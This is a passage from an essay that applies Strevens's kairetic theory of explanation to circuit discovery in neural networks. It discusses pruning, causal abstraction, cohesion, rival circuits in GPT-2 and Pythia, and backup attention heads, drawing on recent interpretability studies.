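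Two translations connect the models. The first, τ, turns a complete state of L into a state of H. The second, ω, turns an intervention on L, such as setting a neuron to zero, into an intervention on H. H is an *exact transformation* of L if, for every intervention I under consideration,

τ(Solve(L_I)) = Solve(H_ω(I)).

"Solve" means finding the values the variables take after the intervention. The equation means that we get the same answer whether we change the network and then translate the result, or translate the change and then run the simple model.

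Geiger and colleagues show that an abstraction that groups low-level variables into high-level ones combines three operations. *Marginalization* leaves variables out, *variable merge* combines several variables into one, and *value merge* treats several values of a variable as the same. They also allow a first step that redescribes the variables without losing information, such as replacing c and d with their sum and difference.

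Value merge is very close to Strevens's weakening. One of their small models has a variable X that can be any whole number from 0 to 9, and a variable Y that is true when X is above 5. We can merge the values 6 to 9 into "high" and 0 to 5 into "low". In the simpler model, Y is true when X is high and false when X is low, which is correct whatever value we set X to. If we put 5 into "high" as well, the model fails, because 5 makes Y false and 6 makes it true. The equation limits how far we can merge values, much as causal entailment limits how far Strevens can weaken a statement.

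A successful abstraction of this kind also seems to meet Strevens's definition of abstraction. "X is high" follows from "X is 7", the simpler rule follows from the original one, and neither "X is high" nor the simpler rule adds a new influence.

The two methods don't always give the same result, because an exact transformation has to hold for every intervention under consideration, including those that would have changed the outcome. If X is 7, a kernel that explains why Y is true needs only the statements that X is high and that Y is true whenever X is high, and can leave out what happens when X is low.

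The extra requirement makes a difference in the example with a and b. The kernel explaining why the output was positive when a was 1 can be that a was above one third and b was not negative. But we can't build an exact high-level model in which a is only "high" or "low" and b is missing, because b determines the result when a is between 0.3 and one third. Here causal abstraction is closer to Woodward's interventionism.

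Researchers can relax the requirement, since Geiger and colleagues let the translations cover only some states and interventions. A researcher could therefore exclude the narrow band. Their theory also covers approximate abstractions. To measure how good an approximation is, researchers set some components to the values they take on a different input and check how often the high-level model predicts the result.

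Causal abstraction therefore supplies the missing step, but it does not determine how far the merging should go. A model that left out everything between the input and the output would have only two variables, and it would be perfectly accurate if it listed the right output for every input. Geiger and colleagues treat several purely behavioural tests of networks as two-variable abstractions of this kind. A table of inputs and outputs does not show how the network works, so something besides accuracy has to limit the merging. In Strevens's theory, cohesion sets that limit.

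### What could cohesion mean inside a network?

Pruning a network for a single input hardly needs a test of cohesion, because deleting components never turns a cause such as "a rock" into a disjunction such as "a rock or a sonic boom". But a search that covers many inputs at once can still group unlike causes together.

A network might label a photo "boat" if 2h + 2w − 1 is above zero, where h detects hulls and w detects water. In a photo of a boat in a dry dock, h is 1 and w is 0. In a photo of a boat almost hidden by a wave, h is 0 and w is 1. A search over both photos has to keep both detectors, because removing h changes the first photo's label and removing w changes the second's. The resulting circuit satisfies even the strongest kinds of minimality, but the single explanation it offers is that the network detected a hull or water. Strevens would count detecting a hull and detecting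 water as two explanations unless the two processes were similar enough, and no test of minimality checks for that similarity.

Strevens's contiguity test doesn't separate the two cases. The test makes sense for a network, because each run traces a path through the space of possible activations, from one layer to the next. But an ordinary photo of a boat afloat, with h and w both at 1, links the two cases. Starting from the dry dock, we can gradually add water and then gradually hide the hull without the score ever falling below 1. The activations change gradually too, so the paths form one connected set.

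Convexity, the stricter requirement that Rubenstein mentions, gives no better result here. Halfway between the two photos, h and w are both 0.5 and the score is still 1, so the set has no gap. If the network ignored any detector below 0.8, the halfway score would be −1 and convexity would separate hulls from water. It seems wrong for the number of explanations to depend on whether the network has such a cutoff, when hull detection and water detection could be just as different from each other in both networks.

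Text changes in discrete steps, since there is nothing halfway between two words. For discrete spaces, Rubenstein suggests looking at which points are neighbours. Two texts could count as neighbours if they differ by one word, and a set of texts would be connected if we could get from any text in it to any other by changing one word at a time without leaving the set. That makes contiguity well defined for language models, but a chain of small edits can connect very different texts, so contiguity may be as permissive here as it was for photos.

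Strevens's judgements about contiguity offer limited guidance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counts aircraft wings of different materials and flexibility as contiguous. Yet when one rock breaks a bottle just before another arrives, he seems to need the two almost identical throws to be non-contiguous, since otherwise the late throw might count as a cause. It is hard to say which precedent would apply to two neurons in a network that do nearly the same thing.

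A more promising approach is to measure similarity within the network. Sun and Toneva have a method for testing whether two networks use the same algorithm, even if nobody knows what the algorithm is. They make a variant of a network by altering components that don't matter to the task, then compare the network with its variant and with the other network. Two networks are close if a linear transformation can turn the activations of one into those of the other fairly well. The score is 0 if a network's own variant is always closer, and 1 if the other network is closer half the time.

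They tried this on transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four that sort the list first and two that count to detect duplicates. They then made 100 variants of each, all at least 96 per cent accurate. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions.

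The measure separates sorting from counting, which give the same answers by different processes, and it does so without referring to physics. Cohesion requires this kind of distinction. The measure also worked on trained language models. On a task of working out which of two people a sentence refers to, the average scores were 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but 0.13 between the families. This agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits. Two pairs of models from different families were more alike than expected, and Sun and Toneva can't explain why.

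The method can also compare two tasks in one network. Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2's activations when it predicts the next piece of text with its activations when it names a word's part of speech. The score was 0.48 across all kinds of text. It was significantly higher for closing brackets, closing quotation marks and sentence-ending punctuation, but not for articles or prepositions. "GPT-2 predicts the next word" may therefore cover several rather different processes, and a circuit for all of them might be as mixed as the circuit for boats.

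For the boat network, a researcher could compare the activations on dry-dock photos with those on photos of hidden boats, and treat the cases as needing separate explanations if the activations were very different. This standard would come from within the science of networks, as Weatherson recommended for economics. Unlike Strevens's standard, it compares the two groups directly instead of looking for a chain of similar processes between them. Similarity also comes in degrees, and nobody has said how similar the activations must be for one explanation to cover both groups.

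The same issue arises when researchers combine high-level models to describe a network more accurately, as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* proposes. If the combination describes different kinds of processes, it may be more accurate but less cohesive.

Hall instead proposed counting processes as alike if grouping them organizes our causal knowledge well. This criterion could group the uses of *induction heads*, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern by finding where it occurred before. Researchers have found evidence that language models reuse them in many tasks. Grouping these uses would be informative even if the texts had nothing else in common.

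### Is a smaller circuit a better explanation?

According to Hadad and colleagues, the field generally treats smaller circuits as easier to interpret. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) examine this preference in *Evaluating Explanations*. They collect *explanatory virtues*, including accuracy, simplicity, unification and the ability to predict new data, from several philosophical traditions and judge how well current methods attend to each. They rate the study of circuits highly for accuracy and moderately for simplicity. They rate it poorly for unification, partly because researchers usually study circuits one at a time and give no special credit to circuits that share components.

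Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity. *Parsimony* is the number of things an explanation mentions, *conciseness* is the length of its description in bits, and *complexity* is the length of the shortest program that could generate it. A circuit's size measures parsimony. They warn that parsimony weights an intricate part the same as a trivial one, and that it isn't always clear what counts as one part. They consider the right measure of simplicity for interpretability an open question.

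None of the three is the same as Strevens's generality. "a is exactly 1" and "a is above one third" each mention one component, so they are equally parsimonious, but only the second is true of a wide range of possible networks. A search that minimizes the number of components does not favor the second statement over the first.

The reasons for valuing the two also differ. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count a property as a virtue only if it makes an explanation more likely to be true. Strevens values generality because he wants an explanation to show what mattered. Likelihood of truth can't be his only reason, because all the abstractions of a true causal model are true, and he still ranks them.

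Backups make the difference clear. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss the criteria that Kevin Wang and colleagues proposed for circuits. A circuit is *complete* if it and the whole network still behave alike after we remove any group of the circuit's components from both. It is *minimal* if each component would matter after we removed some group of the others.

If the circuit contains only m, removing m leaves the circuit with a score of 0, while in the network the backup r takes over and keeps the score at 1. The circuit is therefore incomplete without r. This version of minimality also counts r as necessary, because r matters once m is gone. So these criteria require a component that was silent throughout the actual run. Strevens would exclude r from an explanation of why the score was 1, for the same reason that he excludes the sultan's mother when she only stands by. He could include r if the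 explanandum were that the network keeps its score even when m is removed.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also suggest comparing explanations by accuracy and simplicity, and preferring those where neither can be improved without worsening the other. In the first example with a and b, the circuit with a alone has one component and an error of 0.04, while the whole network has two components and no error. Both meet this standard, so the comparison eliminates bad explanations but doesn't favor either of these two. It therefore doesn't solve Strevens's problem of how to trade accuracy against generality.

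Pruning matches the kairetic procedure well at the start and in its use of a tolerance, but poorly at the steps that make an explanation general:

| Part of the kairetic procedure | Counterpart in pruning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A true starting model | The whole computation, with the hardware in the framework | Good match |
| Causal entailment | Running the retained components | Partial match, since patching can switch on a backup |
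| Deletion | Patching with a fixed value | Closer to idealization; testing every reachable value is closer to deletion |
| Weakening | None | Missing, though causal abstraction can supply it |
| Accuracy | The tolerance | Good match, but pass or fail |
| Generality | Having few components | Poor match |
| Cohesion | None | Missing, with measures of similar activations as a possible start |

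## What if several different circuits pass the same test?

The XOR network described earlier has two faithful circuits that share no components. Its designers built it that way, but researchers have found rival circuits in trained networks too. If several circuits pass the same test, it is unclear which of them, if any, explains what the network did.

### Counting every circuit in a small network

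In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for the researchers to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and learned to compute XOR. The researchers ran each of its circuits with all the other neurons and connections deleted, and found that 85 circuits made no errors.

Méloux and colleagues then looked for ways to read each circuit as a set of logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when neither input is on, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if we count anything above 0.5 as "on", but an AND gate if we set the threshold at 1.5. They accepted a reading of a circuit if the value of every gate followed from the values of the gates feeding into it. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 acceptable readings each, or more than 45,000 in total.

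Starting from the algorithm instead of the circuit did not produce a single explanation either. They took two algorithms for XOR and searched the same network for neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm's variables would. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and in total there were 159 different ways to match their variables to neurons.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but no network had only one.

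These totals overstate the number of rival explanations in Strevens's sense. The 85 circuits need not be minimal. They should include the whole network, since it computes XOR correctly, and the kairetic procedure would discard its superfluous parts. The different readings of a neuron also need not conflict. An activation of 2 is above both 0.5 and 1.5, and the procedure would keep the weakest true statement that still entails the output.

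Preferring small circuits doesn't remove the problem, though. Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that having one extra node is a good reason to reject a quite different explanation. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked when the earlier layers supplied their inputs.

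### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for rival circuits in the language model GPT-2. Their main task is to continue a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to" with the name that has appeared only once. A circuit gets this example right if it gives "Anna" a higher probability than "Tom" when everything outside the circuit is set to zero.

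They first found one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4 per cent of the model's total, and both got every example right. The circuits shared only 96 connections, 4.1 per cent of those in either circuit. Two random selections of the same sizes would overlap by about 2 per cent. Without the penalty, searches from two random starting points produced circuits that overlapped by 18.5 per cent.

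The pattern held on eight other tasks involving grammar and code, where the overlap was between 5 and 11 per cent. When Chen and colleagues ran 20 searches on the naming task with the penalty, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

The first two circuits share 64 per cent of the components that either uses, a larger overlap than for connections. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 54 per cent, because each circuit uses around 70 per cent of the model's components.

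Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about why nearly disjoint circuits can both be faithful. It relies on four assumptions:

- Each connection adds its contribution to a running total that the layers share. The theorem ignores the steps that rescale this total.
- The effect of a set of connections on the output is roughly the sum of their separate effects.
- On every prompt, the network's preferred answer leads the runner-up by at least some margin, and pruning changes each answer's score by less than half that margin.
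- Two sets of connections with little overlap make almost the same total contribution on every prompt.

Both sets therefore give the network's answers. If the preferred answer leads by 4 points and pruning changes no score by more than 1.9, the lead shrinks by at most 3.8 points, so the preferred answer still ranks first.

Most of the result is already in the assumptions, which include two matching sets and pruned outputs close to the network's own. Chen and colleagues use a counting argument to show that matching sets exist. If a network has more circuits of a given size than distinguishable patterns of output, at least two circuits must produce the same pattern. If the excess is large enough, two of those circuits must also overlap very little.

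But the number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the number of prompts. The proof has one connection for each attention head and one for each layer's perceptron, or 12 × 13 = 156 in the smallest GPT-2, so there are at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. Even if each prompt allowed only two distinguishable outputs, 156 prompts would allow 2¹⁵⁶ patterns, so with 156 or more prompts the argument doesn't guarantee that any two circuits match. Two circuits that match each other could also both be wrong. The measured overlaps are therefore much better evidence than the theorem.

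### Can one event have two kernels?

On Strevens's account, an event can have more than one explanation. The procedure can start from different true models of the same event and so end with different kernels, each containing only difference-makers. Often the kernels are parts of one longer explanation, as when one contains the rock's momentum and another contains the quarrel that led to the throw.

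Strevens's example of two guards who kill an intruder at the same moment is a closer parallel to rival circuits, because the descriptions of the two throws become the same once Strevens makes them less specific. Two circuits that each produce the right name might also share one kernel, for example that some attention heads copied the name to the output strongly enough. If the two processes were too different for one cohesive description, the event would have two kernels, and both would be correct.

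Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could tolerate rival explanations that help them predict and control the network. Strevens doesn't need this pragmatic defence, because two kernels can both consist of facts about the same run.

But a kernel has to be true of the actual run, and running a circuit alone doesn't establish that. Suppose the network ranks "Anna" above "Tom" if a score is above zero. Circuits A and B each add 3 to the score, and the rest of the network subtracts 4, so the score is 2. Alone, each circuit scores 3 and passes the test. But removing either one from the complete network lowers the score to 3 − 4 = −1, and the network ranks "Tom" above "Anna".

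Neither A nor B was sufficient in the actual run. The rest of the network contributed −4, so the explanation has to include the fact that A and B together contributed more than 4. The two circuits are therefore parts of one kernel rather than rivals, and each passed the test on its own only because the test removed the −4.

Something like this may be happening in GPT-2. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, about the same as guessing between two names. Yet the rest of the model contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. Either other parts of the model were counteracting the second circuit, or some of the 96 shared connections were essential to it. Removing the first circuit but keeping the shared connections would help decide between these possibilities.

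Chen and colleagues also asked whether any connections are indispensable. They found a path of three connections that produces the right name 86.7 per cent of the time by itself. It runs from the input through the first layer's perceptron and one late attention head to the output. Removing any one of the three connections from the complete model left its accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31 per cent. On this evidence, the difference-maker was the condition that at least two of the three were intact, and a list of connections can't express that condition.

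When the search could not use any of the three connections, it found no circuit with an accuracy above 80 per cent. It succeeded when all the prompts named the two people in the same order, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the path is dispensable once the task is divided. However, the answer is always the first person named in one kind of prompt and always the second in the other. A circuit tested on only one kind could succeed by always choosing the name in the same position, without detecting which name is repeated. Such a circuit would explain a different regularity, so its success wouldn't show that the original regularity can be explained without the three connections.

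### Different circuits, one mechanism

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. In their copying task, a model receives five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and has to predict the target. They used four sets of words that ranged from less to more common in the training data, and a mixed set as a control. They ran ACDC three times per set on each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

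Circuits for different word sets overlapped by 37 to 76 per cent on average, depending on the model. Circuits from repeated searches on the same set overlapped slightly more. Someone who looked only at the connections might conclude that the models have a special mechanism for rarer words.

If that were true, the connections found only for rarer words should help mainly with those words. To test this, Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five word sets and added those found for just one. The added connections improved accuracy on the other sets 81 to 97 per cent as much as on the set they came from. In the four larger models, adding every connection found for at least three sets closed at least 99 per cent of the gap between the common connections alone and a full circuit.

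To make sure this test could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first word of the prompt determined whether a model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall one it had memorized. In six models, direct interventions confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts of the model. In these models, the circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 21 per cent, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

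They also replaced a model's internal state on one input with its state on an input from a different word set. In the four larger models, the output then followed the replacement at least 94 per cent of the time, almost as often as when both inputs came from the same set. But the replacement worked best late in the network, for instance at layer 23 of 24 in one model, where the model may already have computed the answer. The result therefore suggests that the models represent the answer in the same way across word sets, but not that they compute it by the same steps.

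The common core includes a disproportionate number of the attention heads that carry out the usual copying mechanism. In this mechanism, some heads record which word came before each word, and induction heads use that record to continue the pattern.

This helps explain how different circuits could have one kernel. Suppose an attention head's signal can reach the output directly or through a later layer, and either path alone is enough. One search may keep the direct path and another the indirect one. Strevens could weaken both descriptions to "the signal reached the output strongly enough", and the two paths seem similar enough for one cohesive explanation. Pruning alone gives two circuits because it does not include this weakening.

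The same may be true of Chen's circuits, but the copying results can't establish it. Those circuits overlap far more, and no penalty pushed them apart.

### One circuit, different mechanisms

A single circuit can also contain several mechanisms. Many search methods score each connection on every example, average the scores and keep the connections with the highest averages. The averages don't record whether two connections mattered on the same examples.

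Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed two tasks to show what can go wrong. The tasks were addition, such as "10 + 50 =", and remembering which object is in which box. They searched Llama-3.1-8B for a circuit with 5 per cent of its connections, using sums alone, boxes alone or an equal mixture. They scored circuits on a scale where 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model and 0 means it does no better than the model with everything patched.

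| Examples used in the search | Faithfulness on sums | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit is as faithful as the two separate circuits, although neither of those works on the other's task. It largely combines them. Of its connections, 28 per cent are in both separate circuits, 15 per cent are only in the circuit for sums, 55 per cent are only in the circuit for boxes, and 2 per cent are in neither.

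Strevens requires an explanation to be cohesive, meaning that it covers one connected set of similar processes. Whether the mixed circuit meets this requirement depends on what it is used to explain. As a list of connections, it isn't a disjunction, since all the listed connections are in the model. It becomes a disjunction when somebody uses it to explain a single regularity, that the model answers these prompts correctly. Like the circuit for boats, it then implies only that one process or the other produced the answer. If somebody uses it instead to explain one sum, it includes connections that matter only for boxes.

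If the processes differ as much as the poor transfer suggests, the mixed circuit fails cohesion as an explanation of the regularity, despite the shared connections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* point out that all the predators and prey described by the Lotka-Volterra equations are carbon-based and have DNA, but Strevens still denies that those ecosystems have a single explanation. He would want one explanation for sums and another for boxes.

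Variants of a single task are harder to judge. Rai and colleagues varied four tasks without changing the rule, for example by adding a third person to a sentence or changing it from active to passive. They made 136 comparisons between variants across three models. In 43, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits transferred, and in 7 neither did. When only one circuit transfers, its mechanism may include the other, so those cases needn't violate cohesion. The seven cases where neither transferred are better evidence of separate mechanisms.

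The box task shows why even a large difference between two circuits may not mean that they give different explanations. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Yet the circuits for neighbouring positions overlapped by 60 to 76 per cent, and the overlap fell steadily with distance, to 41 per cent between the first position and the eighth. The eight circuits seem to form a chain in which each is similar to the next. All eight might therefore count as one explanation under Strevens's test of contiguity, although comparing the first directly with the eighth suggests two.

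Rai and colleagues recommend grouping the examples before searching for circuits. They grouped examples in which the same connections had high scores, without using task or variant labels. This separated the tasks completely. For the seven pairs of variants with no transfer, it mostly put the two variants in different groups. In four cases the resulting circuits were clearly faithful to different variants, compared with two cases for random groups. For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping, so it is more useful for suggesting where mechanisms differ than for proving that they do.

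### Redundancy, artefact or too fine a grain?

Several circuits may pass the same test because the network is redundant, with several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the behaviour. The variety may also be an artefact of the search or the test. Or the circuits may describe one mechanism in too much detail, so that they differ only in ways that make no difference to the behaviour. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same network.

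Removing circuits from an otherwise intact network would test for redundancy. If two circuits are each sufficient, the behaviour should persist when either one is removed but not when both are. Makou and colleagues say that only this kind of experiment, with several circuits, could give specific evidence of redundancy in the model. Removing any one of their 75 circuits reduced accuracy to less than half a per cent, and removing either of the two GPT-2 circuits reduced it to about chance.

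These results count against complete redundancy, but not decisively. The copying circuits overlap a good deal, so removing one also damages the others. The GPT-2 search rewarded circuits whose removal ruins the model's performance, so it was unlikely to find two that can replace each other. A better experiment would leave the shared connections in place when removing a circuit and use a search without that reward. Researchers would also need to check that both circuits are active in an ordinary run, since one might start working only after the other is removed.

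To detect artefacts, researchers can change something that shouldn't matter. ACDC visits the attention heads within a layer in an arbitrary order. When Chen and colleagues varied that order, the circuits had 353 connections on average, but only 174 connections appeared in all of them. The choice of test also affects how much circuits overlap. With edge pruning, the two least similar circuits for the naming task overlapped by 6 per cent when circuits only had to favour the right name, and by 34 per cent when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

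The stricter test may have removed some accidental solutions, but it also changed what was being explained. Some of the additional shared connections might affect only words other than the two names. It would be more informative to keep the original question and test each circuit on new sentences and a wider range of patched values. Circuits that fail these tests are artefacts, at least as explanations of the general behaviour. Given the example with scores of 3, 3 and −4, it would also be useful to check whether a circuit still suffices when the rest of the network keeps its actual activations. The same check would be useful for the XOR network, because Méloux and colleagues also ran their circuits in isolation.

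If two circuits look different only because we described them in too much detail, a more abstract description should fit both. A researcher could state what each is supposed to compute, such as "which name occurred twice", and swap the corresponding activations between them. If the swaps have the effects predicted from the shared description at each stage, and not just near the output, the circuits probably carry out the same steps. When nobody knows the steps, researchers might adapt Sun and Toneva's measure of similar algorithms to compare two circuits for the same task.

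For the copying task, the evidence suggests that the circuits differ partly because of search artefacts and partly because they are described in too much detail, since they vary between repeated searches yet work on one another's inputs. The question remains open for the naming task, where two circuits give the same answers with almost entirely different connections. We don't know whether they do so by the same steps, or whether either would be sufficient while the rest of GPT-2 is running normally.

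## What explanatory content does a pruned circuit lose?

The best-known circuit in a language model performs the same naming task as the two nearly separate GPT-2 circuits. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found it by hand in *Interpretability in the Wild*. In their example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary". Over many such sentences, the smallest GPT-2 model gives the right name a higher score than the repeated one 99.3 per cent of the time, and the average difference is 3.56 points.

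The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of them detect that a name has occurred twice and signal where it first appeared. Others use that signal to steer a third group, the *name movers*, away from the repeated name, so that they copy the remaining name to the output. Two heads lower the score of whichever name they attend to, which counteracts the name movers.

To switch off a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its activation with its average activation over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. The average carries no information about which name occurs twice, but it still carries what these sentences share, such as that a name comes next.

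### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the right name's lead shrank by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. They called the eight heads with the largest direct effect on the output after the removal *backup name movers*.

Although removing the name movers has little effect, Wang and colleagues were able to find them with *path patching*, which replaces only the part of a head's signal that reaches the output without passing through another attention head. The other heads keep their original activations, so no backup can respond. Patching any of the three name movers this way greatly reduced the lead.

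A search that removes whole heads could discard the name movers and keep the backups, as in the earlier example with m and r. This error would come from the test, and path patching can avoid it.

Wang and colleagues also wanted the circuit to include the backups, so they introduced completeness. In this task, a circuit is complete if it and the whole model give the right name a similar average lead, whichever group of the circuit's heads is removed from both. They couldn't try every group, so they tried random groups, whole classes of heads such as the name movers, and groups that a greedy search chose to make the difference between the two leads large. The circuit passed the first two tests, but on the third the difference reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original lead, so even the circuit with the backups is incomplete.

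A smaller circuit that left out the backup heads and the two opposing heads came within 0.1 of the whole model's lead, while the 26-head circuit missed it by 0.46. The smaller circuit did worse than the larger one on the easier completeness tests and about as badly on the hardest. Someone who cared only about faithfulness would have no reason to add the backup heads.

Wang and colleagues motivate completeness with a model that runs two identical circuits side by side, either of which is enough. Both circuits are active, like the two guards whose scimitars strike the intruder together. A backup that starts working only after damage is more like the sultan's mother, who stands by with a cannonball. The completeness test treats the two cases alike, whereas Strevens would exclude the idle backup from the explanation.

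Some of the backups in GPT-2 were already active before the removal, however. Four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and the other two copied the repeated name. The first four may have slightly raised the score for "Mary" all along. That increase made a difference to a particular answer if "Mary" would have fallen behind without it, with the rest of the network behaving as it actually did. The success of the smaller circuit suggests that "Mary" would usually have stayed ahead, although that circuit also lacks the two heads that lower that name's score.

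Compensation can't be caused only by *dropout*, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout was the cause, but in 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found one layer compensating for another in a language model trained without it. Makou and colleagues think such alternative routes also help to explain why greedy searches return different circuits. If a behaviour can survive the loss of any one of several connections, a small change in the inputs can change which of them the search keeps.

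*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proposes to recover missing parts by combining two kinds of patching. *Noising* puts an activation from an altered input into a normal run, to see whether the behaviour breaks. *Denoising* puts a normal activation into the altered run, to see whether the behaviour returns. Together they can distinguish three ways in which components a and b might combine:

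| How a and b combine | Noising a alone | Denoising a alone |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | No change | The behaviour returns |
| Both are necessary (AND) | The behaviour breaks | No change |
| Their effects add up (ADDER) | The behaviour weakens | The behaviour partly returns |

A search that uses only noising could therefore miss one of two parallel circuits. Denoising would reveal it, so a better test can repair this loss too. But neither test would detect a completely idle backup, because its activation in the normal run is the idle one, and putting that activation into the altered run has no effect. This seems the right result for an explanation of the normal run.

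### Does an explanation have to cover other conditions?

On Strevens's view, an idle backup head helps explain only why the model would still have written "Mary" without its name movers. An explanation of why the model writes "Mary" when the name movers are working can therefore omit the backup head without losing anything.

Woodward and other interventionists think an explanation should show how an outcome would change under other conditions. Someone who knew only about the name movers would expect removing them to stop the model from writing "Mary", and would be wrong. By this standard, the small circuit leaves out part of the explanation.

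Strevens's reply assigns what a circuit leaves out to some other explanandum, but this works only when the omitted part made no difference to the original one. That condition can fail, so we can still show that a circuit leaves out too much. In the earlier example, two circuits each added 3 to a score while the rest of the network subtracted 4. An explanation that mentions only one of the circuits is mistaken about why the score was positive, even if the missing parts also help to answer other questions.

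An explanation on Strevens's account still carries some information about other conditions. The kernel for the broken window covers every throw with enough momentum, so it implies that a faster rock would have broken the window too. For "Mary", a weakened description might say that some heads attended to the right name and copied it strongly enough. This is true of the ordinary run, and also of the damaged one if the backups do much the same as the name movers. It implies that the model would have written "Mary" whichever heads did the copying, but not that other heads would take over if the name movers failed. To infer that, we need to know about the backups.

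So the disagreement is about whether the explanandum includes what the network does when damaged. Wang and colleagues describe a complete circuit as one that contains all the parts used to perform the task, but their test also covers parts that come into use only after a removal. Leaving out an idle backup loses nothing from an explanation of an ordinary answer, but it is a serious loss when the question is why the behaviour is so hard to disable. Researchers who want to disable the behaviour should ask that question.

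### Parts that every task needs

A circuit may also contain parts that matter to the task but aren't particular to it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether circuits are *consistent*, meaning that the same parts recur across examples of a task, and *specific*, meaning that removing a task's own circuit harms performance on that task more than removing another task's circuit does.

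They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the naming task, a multiple-choice question about colours, and an easier and a harder set of science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much patching each part would change the answer and took the top 10 per cent of parts as that example's circuit. The task's circuit was the set of parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They used two estimation methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and ran everything twice, once with attention heads and whole perceptron blocks as the parts and once with single neurons from those blocks.

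| Measure (EAP-IG / RelP) | Heads and blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy a task loses from removing its own circuit rather than another task's | 0.7 / 5.4 points | 29.4 / 26.8 points |

The circuits made of heads and blocks are consistent across examples but barely specific to their tasks. Most pass a test of necessity, since removing them harms their own task more than removing a random set with the same number of heads and blocks. But removing them harms the other tasks about as much as their own. The Boolean logic circuit is an exception on necessity, because its components recur across examples but removing them does little more harm than removing random ones.

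Strevens doesn't require a difference-maker to be specific to one explanandum. Gravity helps to explain both the tides and the path of a cannonball, and its relevance to one doesn't reduce its relevance to the other. Li and Subramani suggest that reuse may be a good feature of models rather than a defect of circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits share 17 components, of which 14 are perceptron blocks that plausibly do general work such as storing knowledge. Those blocks can belong in an explanation of why the model adds correctly.

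The shared components tell us little, though, about why a model that can process text can also add. To answer that question, we put the shared components into the framework and look for what else made the difference. Li and Subramani tried something similar when they removed only the components that one task's circuit had and another's lacked. This worked well for addition, destroying 95 per cent of the accuracy on sums and 25 per cent on the other tasks. For the rest, removing the exclusive components either did at least as much damage to other tasks as to their own or did little damage at all.

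The size of the parts may be the cause. Suppose a block has 1,000 neurons, addition needs ten of them and naming needs a different ten. A search over whole blocks returns the same block for both tasks, and removing it ruins both. Each time, the search keeps 990 irrelevant neurons because it cannot separate them from the ten that matter, much as deleting the rock's colour meant deleting its mass when one statement contained both. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) supports this diagnosis, reporting that many neurons are irrelevant even within components that coarser methods count as important. Smaller units would help here because the problem is that the circuit has too much content.

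Makou and colleagues describe a test, used in many studies, that keeps every outgoing connection of each component with at least one connection in the circuit, rather than only the connections the search selected. In the copying circuits, this made accuracy look up to 85 percentage points higher. A circuit can therefore pass the test even if it lacks connections that the behaviour needs.

### Neurons that rarely recur

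Smaller units create another difficulty because they recur less often across examples. A neuron circuit for one example contains more than 22,000 neurons, and hardly any of them recur in half of the examples. The fixed quota of 10 per cent may be part of the reason, since it fills a circuit with irrelevant neurons if only a few hundred matter. But Li and Subramani tried quotas from 1 to 30 per cent, and neurons recurred far less than the larger components at every quota.

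The few neurons that do recur matter a lot on four of the six tasks. On Boolean logic, removing them did little more harm than removing random neurons, and on the naming task it left accuracy unchanged. The naming result isn't very surprising, since Wang and colleagues' circuit for this task consists of attention heads, and the neuron circuits contain none. Dividing a model into *features* doesn't solve the problem either. Features are patterns of activation that researchers extract with a second network, and they often match recognizable concepts. In Gemma-2-2B, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

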